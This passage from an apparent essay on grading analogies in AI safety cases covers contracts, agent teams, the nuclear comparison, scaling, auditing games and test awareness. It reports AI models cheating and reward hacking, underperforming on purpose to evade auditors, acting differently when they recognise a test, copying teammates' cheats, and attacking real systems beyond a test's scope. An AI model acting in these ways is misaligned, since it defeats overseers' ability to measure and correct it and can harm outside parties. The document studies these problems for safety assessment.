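A developer might also argue from the physics that monitoring will pick up warning signs before any dangerous jump. That claim gets a 0, because only some phase transitions give a warning, and the one in the copying network with standard attention gave none. Researchers have found cases in which a model's internal workings changed before its behaviour did, but according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all of this evidence is retrospective, meaning that researchers studied the finished mechanism first and then looked for traces of it in earlier versions of the model.

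### Contracts and markets

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares designing a reward for an AI system to writing an employment contract, because neither can cover everything that might happen. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk round a vase left in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes has no incentive to avoid the vase.

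Part of the economics of incomplete contracts is pure mathematics. Suppose an agent has one unit of effort and spends m of it on work the principal can measure and 1 − m on work the principal can't. If the principal gains √m + √(1 − m), the best split is half and half, which yields about 1.41. An agent paid only for measured work will set m = 1, and the principal gets 1. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in 1991. In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, an AI agent that keeps optimising an incomplete objective will eventually make the principal's position arbitrarily bad.

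These theorems apply to any agent that meets their assumptions, human or not. Other results assume things that people have and AI agents may lack:

| Result | What it depends on | Does it carry over to AI agents? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paying only for measured work draws effort away from the rest | An agent that maximises its pay and has limited effort | Yes, if training produces a system that acts this way |
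| Optimising an incomplete objective can do unlimited harm | Limited resources, and an objective that nobody updates | Only if people can't correct the objective in time |
| Reputation keeps agents honest | An agent that values future business and that others can recognise | Not unless someone builds these conditions |
| Courts fill the gaps in contracts | Someone the court can fine or punish | Only through the people and companies responsible |

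The reputation result is a theorem too, but its assumptions come from human life. Let g be what an agent gains by cheating once, v the value of continued business in each later period, and δ the weight the agent gives to one period relative to the period before. Honesty pays if

g ≤ δv/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9, future business is worth nine periods' profit, which is enough to deter most cheating. A model that attaches no value to future business has v = 0, so the threat of losing it does not deter cheating.

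The claim that rewarding only part of a task can lead a model to neglect the rest gets a 3 for the kinds of task researchers have tested, because repeated cases of reward hacking have confirmed it. The claim that reputation and the courts will discipline AI agents as they discipline employees gets a 0, because such discipline depends on the agent having something to lose.

Some researchers want to build the missing institutions. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed designing markets for AI agents, with auctions for scarce resources and a controlled boundary with the human economy. Their *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) added audits and reputation systems. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested a related idea on language models playing rival firms in a simulated market. A written ban on collusion made no reliable difference, but a system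 that monitored the agents and imposed penalties cut severe collusion from half of the runs to about 6%. The claim that enforced penalties reduce collusion in that simulation gets a 3. The result doesn't show that the same penalties would work on agents that can hide their dealings or leave the market.

The law has a similar gap. Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues that emerging liability rules assume a single AI agent, but an agent today may pass parts of a job to specialist agents from several other companies. If the job goes wrong, a court first has to work out which company is responsible.

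### Diffusion of responsibility in teams

In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom and then played them the sounds of another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that people feel less obliged to act when others could.

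Even if each bystander is less likely to help in a crowd, the victim may be no worse off. If five bystanders each had an independent 31% chance of helping, at least one would help 84% of the time, about as often as a lone bystander. A safety case must establish whether anyone will catch a problem, so the relevant claim is that the team as a whole does worse than one person would.

*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents could act less safely than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why. It compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the coders could not message one another. The study ran each arrangement about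 30 times on each of five Claude models.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the 95% target. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

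With Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to trade page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its gap on the other.

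To look for diffusion of responsibility, the researchers had another Claude model read every transcript. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed harm, and whether any had tried to fix it. It had to support each finding with a quotation. On the sepsis task, teams generally did these things less often than single agents. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after adjustment for the three behaviours. On the recommender task, the same adjustment explained just 16% of the gap. The researchers assigned the team arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours, so they can't be sure that the behaviours caused the gap. The model reading the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, which could have biased its judgements.

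The researchers then tried remedies that human organisations use. The table gives the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team:

| Arrangement | Sepsis, points | Recommender, points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document from the manager | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document together | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | +24.1 | +12.4 |

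Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. The safety lead was assigned to check the finished program and had permission to change anyone's code. The document hardly affected how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it worked by making each coder more cautious.

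This research shows what it takes to raise a grade. Before anyone studied AI teams, the analogy with human groups deserved a 1 because it had a stated source relation and good evidence from people, but nobody had looked for essential differences. One possible difference is that a bystander may be afraid of looking foolish, while a coder agent that ignores a fault elsewhere may be following its instructions to work on one part of the program.

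That difference matters little to the claim that a team can miss harm that a single agent would have caught. The finding by Shen and colleagues gave a clear prediction, which came true in new runs on several models. The claim gets a 3 for Claude teams that divide up work in this way. All five models are older than Mythos 5.1, and nobody has repeated the experiment with another company's models.

The difference matters more to the claim that naming one responsible agent will solve the problem. That claim gets only a 2. The safety lead's success on the sepsis task first suggested diffusion of responsibility as the explanation, so it can't also count as a test of that explanation. On the recommender task, the lead alone achieved almost nothing. Results were more encouraging on a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, where teams of Opus 4.1 agents with an independent "ethics lead"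 scored higher on ethics than a single agent. A developer who wants to rely on a safety lead should write down the expected gain and test it on its own team.

### The nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. The similarities usually cited are that both technologies have civilian and military uses, affect the balance of power and could cause harm on a global scale. The differences are at least as striking. AI is software with a very wide range of uses, private companies lead its development, and governments don't agree about its risks the way they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

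Hatz defends the comparison between AI and nuclear technology against the common criticism that it is useless, arguing that most of its uses don't require the two technologies to be very similar. It provides concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe rivalry between states over AI. It also provides warnings, such as the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Finally, because governments once seriously discussed such a plan, it is easier to propose something equally ambitious for AI.

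On the five-level scale, the concepts get a 0, and the warnings and bold proposals get a 1. These grades aren't a criticism of Hatz, who doesn't claim more for them.

The proposal to control advanced computer chips as governments control uranium rests on an analogy that comes closer to supporting its conclusion. A state can't build a nuclear bomb without a scarce material that inspectors can track, and training a leading model likewise takes large numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers. But chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect, and anyone who obtains a finished model's weights can run it without repeating the training. The evidence from the nuclear case is also weak. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but alliances and treaties may explain this just as well as uranium controls do, and there is no second nuclear age to compare. The analogy gets a 1 for the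 claim that chip controls would stop dangerous AI from spreading, so the case for those controls has to rest mainly on evidence about chips.

### Do analogies pass for models of AI?

Barnett (2024) argues in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* that comparisons like these give almost no information about how real AI systems behave, yet leave the audience with the impression of "a specific, credible model of AI" when nobody has one. He also thinks people choose them selectively. The researcher Ajeya Cotra compared developing AI to raising a baby chimpanzee or a lion cub, which may be charming when young but attack its owner as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He accepts analogies as explanations, and as evidence if someone first collects all the relevant cases and works out how often each outcome occurs. Otherwise he wants detailed arguments about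 AI itself.

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives the example of an argument that governments should regulate AI because they regulate cigarettes, and AI is like cigarettes in that it might do more harm than good. The argument leaves its whole bridge claim implicit in the word "like".

The best reply to Barnett came from David Manheim, who pointed out that the alternative to explicit analogy is often no better. Barnett had described his own expectations, in which AI systems grow up inside human society and fill human roles, as a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". Manheim objected that this also depends on intuition and metaphor but hides the reasoning, whereas people can at least see what to argue with in an explicit analogy. He added that people will always dispute which past cases belong in the comparison. The objection doesn't refute Barnett, who had said his picture was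 not an argument, but it does show that giving up explicit analogies won't remove the assumptions behind them.

Chris Leong, another commenter, replied that most people need something concrete to think with. He suggested presenting each analogy alongside a plausible rival and explaining which fits better. This is also a good rule for safety cases, because a rival analogy often makes it easier to notice a difference that the first one leaves out.

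Barnett is right that a vivid comparison can't support a claim about risk by itself, but his advice to rely much less on analogies goes too far if it also covers their use in research. Srinivasan and colleagues used the idea of diffused responsibility to identify specific behaviours to look for in thousands of pages of transcripts. Their results could have contradicted the analogy if teams had tested their programs as often as single agents did. Nobody has done similar work with the chimpanzee analogy. Doing so would require explaining what makes a hand-reared chimpanzee dangerous when a golden retriever usually isn't, and then saying what would count as finding the same thing in a model.

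## Grading inferences from one AI system to another

Developers mostly draw conclusions about an AI model from a close stand-in, which may be an earlier model, a smaller one, one that researchers have deliberately misaligned, or the same model in a test. These stand-ins have far more in common with the model than a chimpanzee does. But even two models from one developer can differ enormously in what they can do and how they behave, so these comparisons can be less safe than they look.

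### From an earlier model to a newer one

In its August risk report, Anthropic calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and gives four arguments for this claim, including the argument from predecessors. The other three are based on attempts to train misaligned models on purpose, on how the current models were trained, and on tests of those models. Each argument alone supports at most "unlikely", so "very unlikely" is justified only if the arguments are at least partly independent. But three of the four rely on the same assumption, that researchers can recognise subtle misalignment.

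The source relation is that Anthropic's development methods don't tend to produce dangerous hidden goals, which is why heavy use of the earlier models revealed none. The bridge claim is that this remains true when similar methods produce a more capable model. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", which is a reason to doubt the bridge claim.

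The evidence for the source relation is also weaker than it seemed in April, when Anthropic wrote that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had shown no warning signs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. One happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. The incidents show that a serious event can go unnoticed in the records for seven months, and the continuity argument depends on such events being noticed. They are not evidence of secret goals, because the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation. Anthropic has since searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

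Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from the report itself. METR has also used the same inference, and a reviewer who shares the developer's analogy is less likely to find a difference that invalidates it. When it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR thought Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing some misaligned reasoning that the tests would miss, but considered this unlikely, partly "based on experience with previous models".

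The argument gets a 2. Its source relation is stated, there is some evidence for it, and critics have looked for differences between the systems. But the effect of greater capability is still unresolved, and nobody has tested the bridge claim with a prediction that could have failed. A grade of 2 is too low for the argument to support a claim that hidden misalignment is absent.

Small changes between models can also add up to a large one. The August report covers an unreleased "Model 2". *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic as calling it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. A small change is a good reason to trust the comparison with Mythos 5. But if each new assessment covers only what has changed since the last, differences can build up unnoticed, as they did with the metal hips. A reviewer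 should therefore also compare the newest model with the last one that had a full assessment.

Inferences about ability have held up less well. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results from the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed in every attempt to break in. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. At 95% confidence, 12 successes out of 12 put the true success rate on that network above about 78%. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success against 42.6 hours and $429.

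AISI planted no weakness for the models to find, and it switched off the safeguards that limit their help with hacking in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the other conditions. The network had automated defences but no security team responding to intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks. The models had no internet access. A setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, but no login details. These conditions limit what we can conclude about attacks on real companies, but they don't explain why one model failed and its successors succeeded on the same network. AISI notes that Sol might have got in with more time, a larger token budget or different prompts, so the test shows only that Sol failed within those limits.

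Concluding from Sol's failures that the next model would lack the same abilities would have made a safety case wrong, so the analogy gets a 0 for that claim. It is much more reliable to infer that a new model can probably do what its predecessor could, because developers usually try to preserve abilities.

Graded tests gave a less abrupt picture. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, among other tasks. The table combines AISI's result with those in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

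| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 27% | 59% |

Sol's successes on hard challenges were a sign that it was close to more serious attacks, although its record on the network did not show this. Still, nobody could have predicted the 100% from Sol's other scores.

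Rates of misbehavior also vary between models, even those from the same developer. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was still using. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, while its Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, though the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Flash is Google's cheaper line, so part of the gap between the Google models may come from the type of model rather than its age.

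The newer models cheated less in those comparisons, but a newer model can also misbehave more. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model attacked targets without permission more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did.

Cheating rates measured on older models can also be inaccurate for those same models. Two audits had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one hacking benchmark and in 3.4% of successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of every run by 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successes came from cheating, and excluding them lowered the share of tasks solved from 41.5% to 26.1%. The studies used different models and tasks, so the figures don't show that cheating became ten times as common, but a developer who relied on the earlier rates would have badly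 underestimated cheating on these tasks.

The claim that a new model will misbehave no more often than its predecessor therefore gets a 1, unless the developer can identify what kept the predecessor's rate of misbehavior low and show that this factor hasn't changed.

Predicting a new model's behavior before it is available for testing would raise these grades most. As an invented example, suppose a developer's last four models cheated in 20%, 14%, 10% and 7% of runs on the same test. Each rate is about 0.7 times the one before, so the developer predicts 5% for the next model and writes down that any rate outside 3% to 8% will count as failure. If the new model cheats in 26 of 500 runs, or 5.2%, the inference has passed a test it could have failed and can get a 3 for tasks of that kind. If the rate is 12%, the developer has learned that something in the training changed.

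A hundred million conversations with Opus 4.6 reveal a great deal about Opus 4.6, but it is still only one data point on whether a property carries over from one model to the next. If a property had carried over in each of eight consecutive releases, and the releases were independent, the chance that it would fail to carry over to the next one could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. Releases from one developer are not independent, and some differ from their predecessors much more than others, so the real uncertainty is greater.

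### From a smaller model to a larger one

Large models are expensive to train, so developers experiment on small ones and extrapolate. They do this best for loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. For Chinchilla, the model they built to test their conclusions, which had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives L = 1.94. Ten times as many of both would lower the loss to 1.81. The constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted part of the data in 2024, and their formula gives 1.97 and 1.89, so the predicted fall is about 30% smaller.

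OpenAI tested a similar formula on GPT-4 and described the results in a 2023 technical report. Soon after training began, OpenAI accurately predicted the final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The bridge claim is that the same curve holds at the larger size if the data and training method stay much the same. This inference gets a 3 for loss. It falls short of a 4 because OpenAI's published account gives no margin of error set in advance, but it comes closer than any other inference between different AI models because the developer can list and measure the quantities in the formula.

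Loss has little to do with what a safety case needs to establish, such as whether a model can break into a network. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The predictions were mostly right, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems. Earlier models had got worse with size at judging past gambles by their odds rather than their outcomes, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

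Such surprises are common. In 2025 Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed published data on how task scores change with scale, and found predictable improvement in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as the choice of validation data, could alter the trend completely. Much recent progress has also come from reinforcement learning, which the formula for loss doesn't cover. In October 2025 Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the early part of a reinforcement learning run and used it to predict the model's validation score as the run grew to 100,000 GPU-hours. Their result supports extrapolating within one run, with one set of methods, to a score like the one already measured.

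Results from more recent models confirm the difficulty, although these models differ in training as well as size. An attack on AISI's easier simulated network, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview 22, and that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. Until then, every model would have scored zero on completed attacks, even though Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average. Step counts are better data for a forecast, but the steps are not equally hard, so completing 16 of 32 doesn't mean that half the difficulty remains.

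AISI recognises that its trends are fragile. When it compared openly downloadable models with the leading ones using data up to February 2026, it warned that the result was "not predictive" of whether future open models would repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Thesis9 notes that by December AISI had revised its own forecasts of cyber ability upwards several times in a year.

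The claim that a larger model will still lack a particular dangerous ability gets a 2 when it rests on a smooth curve through smaller models. To raise the grade to a 3, the developer needs several intermediate models and a score that gives credit for partial progress. The developer can then fit the curve to all but the largest of these models, predict the largest one's score, and repeat the test one size up. If the curve correctly predicts three successive models, there is some reason to trust it for a fourth at a similar distance. This applies only to the ability tested, so predicting scores on programming problems correctly gives no reason to trust the same method for hacking.

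### From planted flaws to natural ones

Biologists study mice and fruit flies in place of people, and AI researchers have borrowed their term "model organism" for a model that they deliberately misalign. Like an animal in a drug test, the misaligned model may lack the mechanism that matters. But researchers need models with known flaws to measure how often an investigation misses hidden ones.

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used such a model in an auditing game, in which one team plants a flaw and others try to find it. The planted objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate answers during training, even when that made the answers worse. The first team trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model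 also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective as well as the 47 specific behaviours.

Four teams had three days to find the model's objective, which they hadn't been told. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. Three successes out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 37%, and all the teams studied the same model with the same flaw. In July 2025 Anthropic gave automated investigators the same problem. A single agent solved it in 13% of attempts, and a version that pooled the findings of many agents solved it in 42%.

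AISI researchers reported a harder game in December 2025, in which a red team trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose in certain conditions. The investigators could not reliably tell which ones. Further training on a single correct answer restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

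The way researchers plant a flaw also affects how easily others find it. In 2026 Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty. Investigators had more success finding the behaviour in models trained on invented documents than in models trained on examples of it. If two ways of planting the same behaviour give different detection rates, an auditor cannot assume that either rate holds for a flaw that nobody planted.

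There is direct evidence that some planted flaws are unusually easy to detect. Minder and colleagues found in October 2025 that training a model on one narrow topic leaves a strong trace in its internal activity, even when the model processes unrelated text. An automated investigator could use this trace to identify the training topic. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the trace. They warned that narrowly trained models may therefore be poor substitutes for models with more varied training, which a misaligned model that emerged from a developer's normal process would have had.

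Defenders of model organisms can reply that artificial flaws may sometimes be harder to find than natural ones, because the red team is trying to hide them. They can also plant flaws more realistically, as Anthropic did when it let a model learn to cheat on real coding tasks and then watched for wider misbehaviour. Both points are fair, but a reviewer still can't tell whether results on planted flaws overstate or understate how well investigators would find natural ones. Failing to find a planted flaw is stronger evidence about natural flaws than finding one is. If investigators miss a flaw when they know one may be present, a reviewer has good reason to suspect that they could miss a natural one.

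The inference from auditing games to natural misalignment gets a 2 for the claim that auditors with full access would probably find a hidden objective. The games don't support the claim that they would notice a model underperforming on purpose, because auditors couldn't reliably detect this in the games themselves.

Naturally arising cases could raise the first grade, and their number is growing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines nine of 43 test runs in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 25 cases with elements of both overreach and deception. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The cheating runs in Kouremetis's study also arose naturally, since nobody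 trained those models to cheat on the tasks.

Unlike in the feared case, the misbehaviour in these cases was visible in the transcripts. A flaw that left no trace would not be in any catalogue. These cases are still much better than planted flaws for testing whether a method works on what ordinary training produces. When AISI measured cheating in July 2026, it checked its automated detector against cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how much the detector missed, and described its results as lower bounds. Developers could test auditors in a similar way. Before publishing the next natural case, a developer could give the model to a team that hasn't heard about the case, record an estimate of how likely the team is to find the problem, and see whether it does. Several successes across different kinds of flaw would justify a 3 for flaws of those kinds.

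### From tests to real use

Every safety test has to stand in for use by real people. The puzzles in the cyber template raise the question of whether test tasks are like real ones. Test awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test, raises the further question of whether the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, even when the tasks are alike. The source relation is that a model behaves well in tests because of dispositions it has in every setting. The bridge claim is that nothing about being in a test accounts for the good behaviour.

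Models were already good at telling tests from real use in 2025. Needham and colleagues measured this by giving several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. In an automated audit later that year, about 13% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcripts included a comment from the model that it might be in a test.

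Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and there is evidence that it can. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals associated with tests in Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some cases. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that the models they studied took covert actions less often when aware of being tested. Better recognition of tests may therefore explain part of the large fall in scheming that the two organisations measured after training.

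By November 2026, Anthropic was measuring both steps together. A judge model scores readings of a model's internal activity from 1 to 10 on whether the model "internally treats the situation as a test" and lets this shape a real choice. The share of audit transcripts that scored 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card and criticizes the card for giving almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behavior.

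An example shows why that estimate matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of audit transcripts, awareness shapes its choices in 43% of them, and awareness always prevents misbehaviour. If, without awareness, the model would have misbehaved as often in those transcripts as in the rest, its true rate of misbehaviour is 1% ÷ 0.57, or about 1.8%. If it would have misbehaved in all of them, the true rate is 44%. The 43% figure is compatible with either rate. It is also compatible with awareness making no difference to safety, because the choices that awareness shapes may be harmless.

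Awareness of being tested can make a model behave worse. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated in September, Claude's assignment was to break into systems, and the testers told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude accepted this and treated whatever it found as a permitted target. A mistake had connected it to the internet, so it attacked real systems and caused harm. A reviewer therefore can't assume that test results always make a model look safer than it is.

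Real use also differs from tests in ways unrelated to awareness. Developers often test agents alone, but customers run them in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on about 20,000 agents running on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat copied it. Even on a new problem with no earlier work to copy, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. For these models, the inference from good behaviour when working alone to good behaviour in a team gets a 0. Vaid's experiments are good evidence because they changed one condition at a time.

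An inference from how a model behaves in tests to how the same model behaves in ordinary use gets a 1 if the developer has measured only how often the model recognises tests. It gets a 2 if the developer has also changed the cues that reveal a test, kept the task the same, and found that the model's behaviour hardly changes. It gets a 3 only if the developer has predicted a rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use and then checked the prediction there.

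Public complaints can't supply that rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving, of which an automated classifier rated 121 as severe. These reports can help find kinds of failure that the tests left out, but nobody knows how many sessions passed without a problem. The developer could instead draw a random sample of real sessions, with users' permission, and have people who don't know the prediction judge them. If the test rate was 1% and the prediction was that the rate in real use would not exceed 2%, finding 10 failures in 1,000 sessions would put the true rate below about 1.7%, at 95% confidence. That would support the inference for common failures, but a sample of this size would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million sessions.
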